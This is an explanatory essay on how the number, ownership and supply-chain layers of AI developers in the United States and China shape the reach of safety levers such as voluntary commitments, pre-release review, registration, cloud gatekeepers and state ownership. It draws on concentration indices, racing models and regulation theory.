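# How the structure of a national AI ecosystem shapes what safety governance can reach

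## What the structure of an AI ecosystem is and how it is measured

An AI ecosystem consists of the organisations in a country that build, host, fund or deploy artificial intelligence, and the ties between them. These organisations include the laboratories that train models, the cloud companies that rent computing power to those laboratories, the businesses that put models into products, and the investors, universities and ministries that pay for the work. An ecosystem is concentrated when a few developers do most of the advanced work, and dispersed when that work is spread across many developers, which may include state enterprises, universities and public laboratories as well as private firms. The United States leans towards concentration and China towards dispersal, though the size of the difference depends a good deal on what is counted.

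Safety governance is the set of rules, agreements and institutions that governments use to try to keep AI from causing serious harm. Governments have asked companies for voluntary promises, reviewed models before release, set up official registers, and put conditions in purchase contracts. Each of these is a lever, a way for a government to change what developers do. A lever's reach is the share of risky activity that it covers and changes. A licence that binds three companies has far more reach when those three do all the risky work than when thirty others do the same work without one.

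Suppose a government decides that every advanced model must pass a test for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, before the public can use it. Officials first need a list of the organisations that train such models. They also need to know who owns each one, because a ministry can instruct the managers of a state company but can only regulate, pay or persuade a private one. They need to know whose data centres the developers rent, because the owner can cut off a developer that skips the test. Finally, they need to know whether each developer keeps its model on servers it controls or publishes it for anyone to copy, because a failed test changes very little after publication.

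### Number, ownership, layer and release

The number of developers that count as capable depends on the standard used. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Only 8 of them offered a model of the best quality available at its price. Developers tend to hold that position for only a few months, so a list of the leading ones is soon out of date. The right number for a safety regulator lies somewhere between 8 and 47, depending on how far behind the best a model can be and still do damage.

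Epoch AI, a research institute whose databases supply most of the public figures on the industry, sorts models into several overlapping categories. It calls a model "frontier" if it ranked among the top five by training computation when it was released. A "large-scale" model took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) to train, a threshold that stays fixed as the industry trains larger models. A "notable" model advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or is heavily cited. Two writers using the same database can name different leading countries depending on which category they count, as happened with the figures for 2025.

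Industry owns nearly all notable new AI models. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, attributes 87 of the notable models of 2025 to companies, one to a university working alone, and a handful to joint and other projects. But "industry" covers both private firms and state-owned or state-controlled enterprises, a distinction that matters a great deal in China and hardly at all among American model developers.

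The layers of an ecosystem are the successive steps of production. The OECD distinguishes chips and other hardware, cloud infrastructure, data, general-purpose models, and the applications that reach users. A country can have many firms at one layer and very few at the layer beneath, and one firm can operate at several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications.

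A developer can release a model only through an interface, so that customers send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the model themselves. According to Stanford HAI, 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released this way. A developer can instead publish the trained parameters, which makes the model open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Someone in another country who fine-tunes an open-weight model becomes a developer for some purposes, but a count of the original builders will not include them.

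### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Economists summarise the number and relative size of firms in one figure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). One takes each firm's market share in per cent, squares it, and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Five firms with 20 per cent of the market each score 5 × 20² = 2,000. If one grows to 60 per cent and the others shrink to 10 per cent each, the score rises to 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000. A monopoly scores the maximum, 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. A score of 2,000 is equivalent to five equal firms, and 4,000 to two and a half, even though five firms are still in the market. American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800, equivalent to between five and six equal firms, as highly concentrated.

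Squaring the shares gives small firms almost no weight in the index. A hundred companies with 0.1 per cent each would together add one point. This matters little to competition authorities, because tiny firms do not set prices. It matters more in safety work, where a small developer that releases a dangerous model does as much harm as a large one. The index is a fair guide to how much activity a government can cover by dealing with the largest firms, but it gives little indication of how many developers the government would miss.

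The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the whole supply chain on this scale with data as of July 2026. Frontier model developers scored about 490 in 2025, equivalent to a market of about 20 equal firms. Usage of the models scored about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms, and cloud infrastructure scored 1,410, equivalent to seven. All three are below the 1,800 line. Scores further up the chain are much higher, at 8,100 for the advanced packaging of AI chips and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced circuits, which only one company makes.

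When Akimitsu grouped the same kind of model releases by the developer's country, the index came to about 5,539, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. This is about ten times the index for individual developers, mostly because adding shares together before squaring them gives a higher total. For example, twenty firms with 5 per cent each have an index of 20 × 5² = 500. If ten of them are in one country and ten in another, the index by country is 50² + 50² = 5,000, even though each firm's share is unchanged.

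The real figures are close to this example. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in Akimitsu's sample, and American organisations released 68. Those two shares alone give a country index of roughly 4,000. The higher figure of 5,539 comes from the first seven months of 2026, when the sample had only 23 models, and Akimitsu marks it as provisional. For 2025, the last full year, the ratio between the two indices is therefore closer to eight to one.

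The country-level and firm-level figures are relevant to different parts of governance. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have covered nine in ten of the models in the 2025 sample, while neither government alone had jurisdiction over half. Each government would still have to enforce the agreement on many domestic firms, and the firm-level figure is the relevant one for that task.

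All these scores have weaknesses. The developer index counts releases, so a minor model counts as much as the best in the world, and a company that releases five variants appears five times as large as a company that releases one. The usage index comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which passes software developers' requests to whichever model they choose, and its traffic is evidently a poor measure of who has the customers. Models from Chinese developers drew about 66 per cent of that traffic in July 2026, but an October 2026 analysis listed among Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* research found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

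Akimitsu's sample of 164 "frontier" models in one year must use a broader definition than Epoch AI's, which includes only models that ranked in the top five by training computation at release. Stanford HAI used a stricter selection, limited to models that specialists consider notable, and counted 50 from the United States and 30 from China in 2025. This reverses the order, though China has more organisations producing substantial models.

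### The index for each country

A world index does not show how many firms an American or Chinese regulator faces at home. Stanford HAI's chart of notable models by organisation can be used to make a rough estimate for each country. OpenAI leads the American list with 19 models in 2025, followed by Google with 12, Anthropic with 7 and xAI with 5. The American index is about 2,200, equivalent to four and a half developers with equal shares. In China, Alibaba leads with 11 models, followed by DeepSeek and Tsinghua University with 4 each, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai with 3 each. The Chinese index is about 1,700, equivalent to nearly six equal developers.

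This difference is smaller than the usual contrast between the two countries suggests, and it is sensitive to a single company's output. If OpenAI had released ten notable models instead of nineteen, the American figure would fall to about 1,840. The chart also covers only the twenty most productive organisations and counts a joint model once for each partner.

Akimitsu's wider sample allows a partial check. The world index is the sum of each country's index multiplied by the square of its share of the world total, expressed as a fraction. China's share is 0.48 and the United States' is 0.41, so a world index of 490 is possible only if their national indices average about 1,200 or less. Both countries therefore look more dispersed when more models are included, which means the concentration is at the top.

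Other measures separate the countries more clearly. In *China's AI Policies*, a draft report hosted by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted the organisations behind very large models as of September 2026. Twelve Chinese organisations had published a model with at least 500 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Two US organisations had done so, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab. The count also includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, on the assumption that their unpublished models are at least that big.

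The count leaves out a major developer in each country. Meta, one of the largest users of AI computing power, is not among the six American organisations because its latest published model is below the size threshold. ByteDance is not among the twelve Chinese organisations because the count adds developers of closed models only for the United States. Epoch AI had already listed a ByteDance model among the 33 that it knew, in about mid-2025, to have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Adding both companies would still leave China with roughly twice as many organisations at this scale as the United States. Most other countries in the count have only one organisation above even the lowest threshold, 100 billion parameters. South Korea, with five, is the main exception.

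For cloud services, the market shares that Jernite and colleagues collected for mid-2025 give an index of about 2,500 for American providers, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google taking 82 per cent of revenue. For China, the published shares give about 1,200, which is a minimum because nearly a third of the market went unreported. The top three providers there hold 52 per cent. In cloud computing for AI, however, Alibaba alone has almost 36 per cent and the Chinese index rises to at least 1,760, so the gap between the two countries is smaller in the segment that AI developers use.

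| Measure | United States | China | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI, notable models by organisation, 2025 | about 2,200 | about 1,700 | Stanford HAI |
| HHI, cloud revenue, mid-2025 | about 2,500 | at least 1,200 | Jernite and colleagues |
| Organisations with a model of 500 billion parameters or more, September 2026 | 6 | 12 | Jernite and colleagues |
| AI-related companies' share of stock-market value, September 2026 | 38% | 21% | Jernite and colleagues |

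The last row compares the most valuable listed companies in each country. All ten in the United States have major stakes in AI, whereas the Chinese top ten includes banks, an oil company and a distiller alongside technology firms. Slowing the leading AI companies would therefore put a larger share of the country's savings at risk in the United States than in China. This gives the American companies a kind of weight that the HHI, which measures competition between developers, does not capture.

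### The United States: five laboratories and their landlords

Five American laboratories use far more computing power than other laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much each had available in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips, a standard processor for AI work. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, 0.6 million. These estimates have wide margins of error, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Among these five alone, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is about 2,200, only slightly above the 2,000 it would be if their shares were equal, so no single laboratory dominates the group.

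None of the five is a state enterprise, but they depend on one another and on a few suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory mostly use their parent companies' chips. SpaceX built its own data centres and has begun renting some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google.

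Google competes with Anthropic, rents computing power to it and, like Anthropic, rents spare capacity from other firms. Large cloud companies also own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The HHI treats every firm as independent, so it understates how closely these companies are connected. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government can use AI developers' dependence on cloud companies, because a rule that binds a cloud company can also bind the developers that rent from it.

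Outside this core, the American ecosystem is much more scattered. Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab, Arcee AI and Poolside have all published models of more than 100 billion parameters. Jernite and colleagues also point to hundreds of university laboratories, non-profits and start-ups that maintain open software, datasets and smaller models, including the fully open Olmo family. Federal funding and contracts go most easily to the big companies, and little of either reaches these smaller organisations. A safety policy designed around the five laboratories would cover the developers with the most computing power but not most of the organisations in the ecosystem.

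### China: private builders, local money

Private companies have led both the development and deployment of generative AI models in China every year since 2023, when the country began requiring public-facing generative AI services to file with regulators before launch. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, found this by analysing more than 6,000 of the filings, up to November 2025. The companies ranged from Alibaba to the education company TAL, and included a few foreign firms such as Tesla. These records do not fit the common picture of the central government running one national effort with companies as its instruments.

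State-owned enterprises had filed far fewer models. The telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom had filed three and five, and the computing group Inspur seven. Universities and public research institutes had also filed models. Some, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, build general-purpose models, but more serve a single field. For example, Tongji University's civil engineers filed "CivilGPT", and a government information centre in Guangxi filed a model for legal co-operation with South-East Asia. Public hospitals had registered five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks seven customer-service bots. On this evidence, state bodies mostly fill niches that private companies have left empty.

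The private firms also pursue different goals. DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrate on large general-purpose text models, and their founders speak of human-level AI as a long-term aim. Qian found that such firms are a minority among the leading developers. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent spread their filings over shopping, entertainment, office software and many other areas. A regulator worried about the most capable systems would find them in a small fraction of the entries in a very large register.

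The Chinese state owns little of the model layer but a good deal of the infrastructure beneath it. State-owned China Telecom and China Mobile together hold almost 22 per cent of the country's public cloud market, according to figures that Jernite and colleagues collected.

The ecosystem is geographically concentrated. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for more than 80 per cent of all models developed and deployed, and the top three account for more than 60 per cent. This is partly due to talent and wealth, and partly due to local subsidies. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) in 2025, and Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models. Dozens of cities in these five regions pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing, and some local governments also offer vouchers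 for computing time.

These payments give companies a reason to register, which most regulators would welcome. They also reward companies for filing whatever they have wherever the bonus is highest, and Qian warns that some entries may have been filed mainly for the bonus. The provincial shares therefore partly reflect which provinces can afford the subsidies.

The records leave out military research, systems that companies use only internally, and services abroad. They list families of models and omit most updates, so DeepSeek's successive releases make up one entry. A filing names the organisation that submitted it but not who financed the work or supplied the chips, although a central plan would be most likely to show in the funding and chip supply.

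*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Chinese industrial policy that usually supports whole sectors and lets firms compete for the money, with 80 per cent of that competition taking place at the local level. Jernite and colleagues give the central government a larger role. They describe Five-Year Plans that bind every level of government, state enterprises that build computing hubs, and a national fund that invests in AI companies. Qian's subtitle, "a free-for-all, not a central plan", probably overstates the case, and the body of the analysis uses the more careful word "hybrid". The central government sets the aims and supplies part of the capital, local governments compete to attract companies, and the companies, most of them private, decide what to build.

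## Why the number and ownership of developers change a regulator's reach

A simple sum makes the idea of reach precise enough to compare one lever with another. It is a bookkeeping device with no literature behind it, and it needs three numbers for each developer:

- w, the developer's share of the country's risky activity, as a fraction of 1
- c, which is 1 if the lever covers the developer and 0 if it does not
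- p, the chance that a covered developer does what the lever requires

Reach is the total over all developers:

R = w₁c₁p₁ + w₂c₂p₂ + … + wₙcₙpₙ

Suppose five large laboratories do 80 per cent of the risky work in a country and forty-five small ones do the rest. If a rule covers only the five large ones, and each obeys it with probability 0.95, its reach is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If all fifty had equal shares, a rule covering five of them would have a reach of about 0.1, and officials would have to find and inspect forty developers to get back to 0.76.

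Nobody can measure w directly, and training computation is only a rough substitute. The sum also counts good behaviour that would have happened without the lever. For example, a promise by companies to keep doing what they already do can have no effect even if it covers every company and all of them comply. In such cases, p should be the increase in compliance that the lever causes.

### Weakest-link risk

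The sum suits harms that grow with the amount of careless activity, such as fraud carried out with chatbots. It is a poor guide when one developer can cause the whole harm, for instance by publishing a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen. Then the important figure is the chance that every developer complies. If each complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others, that chance is 0.95⁵ = 0.77 for five developers and 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.08 for fifty. With every developer covered, R is 0.95 in both cases. For fifty developers to be as safe as five on this measure, each developer's chance of failing to comply would have to fall from one in twenty to one in two hundred.

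The calculation should include only developers able to cause the harm. The OECD counts 8 language-model developers with the best quality for their price and 47 in all, which would give chances of 0.66 and 0.09 that every developer complies. Developers are also unlikely to be equally careful. If four comply with probability 0.99 and a fifth with probability 0.5, the chance that all five comply is only 0.48. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this kind of problem the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

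It is a strong assumption that developers comply independently of one another. If they all rent from one cloud company, which either enforces the rule or does not, they comply or fail together, and the chance that all comply is 0.95 whether there are five or fifty. But a firm may also gain more from cheating when most others comply, so that at least one firm nearly always cheats. Depending on how the developers' behaviour is linked, the chance that all comply can therefore range from 0.75 to 0.95 for five developers, and from zero to 0.95 for fifty.

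### Agreement among few and among many

The chance of compliance may depend on how many developers there are. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. A collective good benefits every member of a group once anyone has provided it. Each member gets only a fraction of the benefit from what they spend, so each spends too little, and the fraction shrinks as the group grows. For example, a shared testing laboratory might cost $15 million and save the industry $100 million in accidents and lost trust. If the industry had five equal firms, each would gain $20 million and could justify paying for the whole laboratory, but if it had fifty, each would gain $2 million and would wait for another firm to pay. Olson argued that even small groups usually provide less than would be best for them, and that their largest member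 tends to carry more than its share of the cost.

Olson also distinguished two kinds of shared goal. Firms lobbying for a lower tax lose little if an outsider benefits too, so they welcome new members, but firms restricting output to raise prices can lose everything to one outsider who expands production. They need nearly everyone to join, so each firm can hold out for better terms. Sharing test methods is like lobbying. A promise to delay new models is closer to restricting output, because a firm that releases anyway can take the others' customers. Having few developers should therefore help a good deal with sharing test methods and rather less with delaying models.

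A large group can still organise if its members get something that outsiders do not. Olson's example is the American Farm Bureau, which had 466,000 members in 1921, when joining gave farmers priority access to advisers partly paid by the government. Membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, even as the Bureau won more laws that farmers wanted. Olson attributed the fall to limits on what the advisers could do for the organisation. The cash that Chinese cities pay for filing a model is a similar private reward. With enough money or coercion, a government can offset the difficulty of organising a large group.

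### The bargaining power of large firms

The small size that helps a group of developers keep a promise also helps it lobby. ProMarket (2021) explains that the economist George Stigler took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organise better than scattered consumers. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which officials then design and operate "primarily for its benefit". Each company has a great deal at stake, while each voter loses too little to make learning about the policy worthwhile.

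Control over the entry of rivals is one of the main things an industry wants from the state, because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. A licence for advanced AI models would give officials a similar power. On Stigler's reasoning, the largest developers should favour a licence with high fixed costs, which they can afford more easily than their competitors, and press for tests that their own models already pass. The regulator would then have full coverage and high compliance, but the rule would change very little.

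Stigler had less evidence about concentration than later users of the theory tend to suggest. He called it only a "plausible conjecture" that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign. He did test whether American states licensed occupations earlier where the occupation was larger or more of its members lived in big cities. Only nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, though all nine were in the expected direction. Small firms can also do well in politics. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. A dispersed industry may therefore win exemptions for its smallest members, including any that could cause a weakest-link harm.

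A later ProMarket essay argues that Stigler overclaims, since not all regulation serves the industry. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's softer version of Stigler's claim, that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour big firms. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can bear that cost more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman's version seems more useful for AI, and it means that regulation partly shapes an ecosystem's structure. A costly safety rule can drive out small developers, which makes the remaining ones easier to cover and gives them more influence over the next rule.

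### Racing

Companies may also cut corners because they fear that a rival will win. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

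A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams do not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The extra risk matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when gain and cost are equal:

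s = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if this is more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, μ is how much capability matters relative to skipping precautions, and e is how much a team minds a rival winning. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. The risk rises because a team's own safety matters only if it wins. With more rivals it is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from being careless.

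Adding teams also raises the risk when all teams know one another's capabilities, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the formulas for teams that know only their own capability give a risk of 3.0 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the risk rises from about 10 per cent with two teams to about 22 per cent with five. AI developers publish test scores and watch one another closely, so their situation is probably closer to this second case.

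In the model, racing teams also have a reason to want regulation. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the model to study a promise to share extraordinary profits, gives each team's expected gain. When μ and e are both 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, five racing teams can each expect 0.04. A rule that held all five to full safety would raise this fivefold, to 0.20. For two teams, the same rule would only double the expected gain, from 0.25 to 0.50. A larger group of developers therefore stands to gain more from a binding rule, although by Olson's argument it is less able to arrange one itself.

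Critics have mostly objected to what the model leaves out. In the comments on *AI arms race*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader pointed out that teams need some safety for their systems to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) spreads the race over many rounds and adds a chance that the public finds out about a team's unsafe work, in which case the team earns nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues more broadly that liability, coordination and the value of reliable products can all change the result. Competition makes developers less safe under particular conditions, and a regulator can change some of those conditions.

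The number of teams may also matter less than how far apart they are in the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent did. But the race was short, and the analysis behind these findings was exploratory and not preregistered.

Having only a few firms does not guarantee safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which there are only three frontier companies and the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent. The probability falls to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These figures are assumptions, not estimates of the real danger. In every case the paper reports, removing the contest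 first closes most of the gap between racing and coordination.

### Making third parties enforce the rules

A government that cannot reach fifty developers may be able to reach a few firms on which all fifty depend. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. A fraudulent company's accountants are an example. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists Kraakman's four conditions:

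- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter it.
- The gatekeepers lack enough private reason to stop it.
- They can stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers exist.
- Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also distinguished three roles. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities, a bouncer refuses to serve people who fail a simple check, and a chaperone monitors a client throughout a long relationship. A cloud company could act as a bouncer by refusing to rent chips to a developer without a safety certificate. To act as a chaperone, it would have to monitor what customers do with the chips, which is harder and more intrusive.

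Enforcing a rule through a few cloud companies can make full compliance more likely. If fifty developers rent all their computing from three cloud companies, and each company independently has a 0.95 chance of enforcing the rule completely, the chance that all fifty developers comply is 0.95³, or about 0.86. If each developer instead decided independently, with the same 0.95 chance of complying, it would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. But a lapse by one cloud company would release about a third of the developers at once.

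The third condition matters a great deal because a developer can buy its own chips or rent them abroad. Zittrain's history includes a case in which the intermediary became unnecessary. The US Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of file-sharing software because the newest networks often had no central service to shut down. An open-weight model running on a user's own computer raises much the same difficulty.

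A gatekeeper may also be reluctant to do the job. A cloud company that owns shares in a laboratory, as some American ones do, would lose money by cutting it off. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) examines a proposal to ask gatekeepers only to report their suspicions to a regulator. Reporting costs less than refusing a customer, but the regulator must then be able to act on the reports. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms that the law requires to do more, by inspecting their business partners and punishing violations. This helps understaffed regulators, but a badly designed system gives private companies a great deal of power without holding them accountable for it.

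### When the state owns the developer

A government has more direct control over an enterprise it owns. It can appoint the managers, set the budget and order a test without first passing a law. In the sum for reach, c is therefore 1 from the start for a state-owned enterprise.

It does less for p, because of the principal-agent problem: the ministry relies on the enterprise's managers, who know more about the work and have aims of their own. The ministry may want careful testing, but it also judges the managers on revenue, jobs and technical progress, and much of what it knows comes from the managers' own reports. A regulator of private firms also has trouble seeing inside them, but it can fine them, and their shareholders lose the money. A fine on a state enterprise mostly moves money from one public account to another, and closing the enterprise destroys a public asset. Officials can still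 dismiss the managers, but the safety regulator seldom controls appointments.

In China the state does not act as a single owner either. Brødsgaard, a scholar of Chinese politics, traces the term "fragmented authoritarianism" to a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, which grew out of research on energy policy. In the introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992), Lieberthal explained that below the very top, many bodies share authority, and often none can give the others orders. Several bodies must agree to a large project, and each can block it, so they bargain over money and other resources. The reforms that began in the late 1970s increased the bargaining by letting local governments and agencies raise funds outside the central budget. A safety regulator in such a system might have to negotiate with a state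 enterprise's ministry and its home province before it could enforce anything.

Lieberthal cautioned that the evidence for this account came mostly from economic agencies, and that the book's chapters on personnel, education and the military found much less bargaining. No one seriously questioned the top leaders' right to decide. One chapter, on the retirement of officials, found that mid-level officials treated a vague policy as no policy at all, but were more likely to carry out clear and detailed instructions. A precise order from the top to test models for a named danger should therefore be more likely to be carried out than a general call for safe AI. Bargaining was most common where tangible resources were at stake and the policy left room for interpretation, which fits computing centres and subsidies better than political censorship.

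Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism*, asked whether that model of Chinese government had survived the centralisation of power under Xi Jinping. Lim's test case was the policy of joining military and civilian industry, for which Xi set up and chaired a central commission in 2017. The planning agency, the military and the body that supervises state enterprises still did not appear to have unified preferences, and about a dozen state conglomerates still controlled defence work from research to procurement. Lim concluded that it was too early to say whether the fragmentation had ended. A newer test on AI would be more useful than either side's general claims.

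Direct state ownership covers only a small share of China's model development but a larger share of its cloud infrastructure. If ownership extends the state's reach over private developers, it may do so mainly by giving the state control over some of the cloud providers those developers rely on.

### Predictions

The theories disagree about concentrated ecosystems. When there are few developers, they are easier to find and promises are easier to keep, but companies can also weaken the rules more easily. In a dispersed ecosystem, the written rules may be stricter but harder to enforce. For each lever, the table gives the result that seems most likely and an observation that would count against it.

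| Lever | Concentrated ecosystem | Dispersed ecosystem | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Most risky activity covered; firms share test methods but break costly promises to slow down | Many developers never sign | A large group keeps a costly promise without payment or threat |
| Review before release | Officials can examine each model closely, but leading firms shape the tests | Long queues or shallow checks | Officials block a leading firm's model, or examine hundreds in depth |
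| Registration | Officials learn little that is new | Officials find unknown developers, but conduct changes only with a penalty or reward | Registration alone makes developers more careful |
| Compute thresholds | A few firms above the line do most of the risky work | Many capable developers stay below the line or win exemptions | Serious harms in a dispersed ecosystem come almost entirely from above the line |
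| Government purchasing | Large firms with many private customers can refuse the terms | Developers that need public contracts comply; others ignore the terms | A leading firm changes all its products to win one contract |
| Party oversight and state ownership | Precise orders work quickly; punishment is difficult | Orders weaken as they pass through local governments and private firms | Vague orders work as well as precise ones |
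| Control of intermediaries | Small gain, since officials can already reach the developers | Large gain if a few firms control the layer beneath | Developers easily switch to suppliers outside the rule |
| Export registration of open-weight models | Few publishers to watch, but no control over copies | One unregistered release can defeat the rule | Registration limits the use of a model after publication |

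## Voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to do something that the law does not require. Governments often try voluntary commitments first, because they need no new law and a small group of companies can agree to them quickly. On 29 September 2026, executives from six companies met President Trump at the White House and signed an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These companies own the five American laboratories with the most computing power, so one meeting covered most of the country's most advanced AI work.

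### How a pledge works

What a pledge can achieve depends on who requests it, what the companies promise, who checks compliance, and what a company loses by breaking it. The White House requested the September accord, in which companies promised four layers of control. Their staff monitor each model for dangerous abilities during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. No public inspector takes part, and the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

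A company that breaks such a promise therefore faces mostly indirect consequences. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, points out that the accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so tougher rules remain a threat, though a weak one while the president prefers self-policing. The company can also lose customers, investors or staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This pressure should be strongest where a few laboratories compete for the same scarce researchers.

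Signing a pledge sets a developer's c to 1 in the sum for reach, but it raises p only if the developer changes what it does.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The best evidence comes from an earlier set of eight commitments, which the Biden administration secured in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

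The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One is whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and another is whether it reports its safety evaluations. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

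Companies scored 52 per cent on average in the version that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence. The average scores for the eight commitments varied even more than the companies' scores.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and other ways to trace AI-made content | 92% |
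| Public reporting of abilities, limits and tests | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find dangerous behaviour) | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

Model weights are the trained parameters, and a thief who copies them can run the model without any of its owner's safeguards. The score for protecting them is the least certain in the table. The published average is 17 per cent, with 11 companies on zero, but the detailed tables in the longer version give 23 per cent. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has full marks in those tables but zero in the published average. Weight security has the lowest average of the eight commitments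 with either figure.

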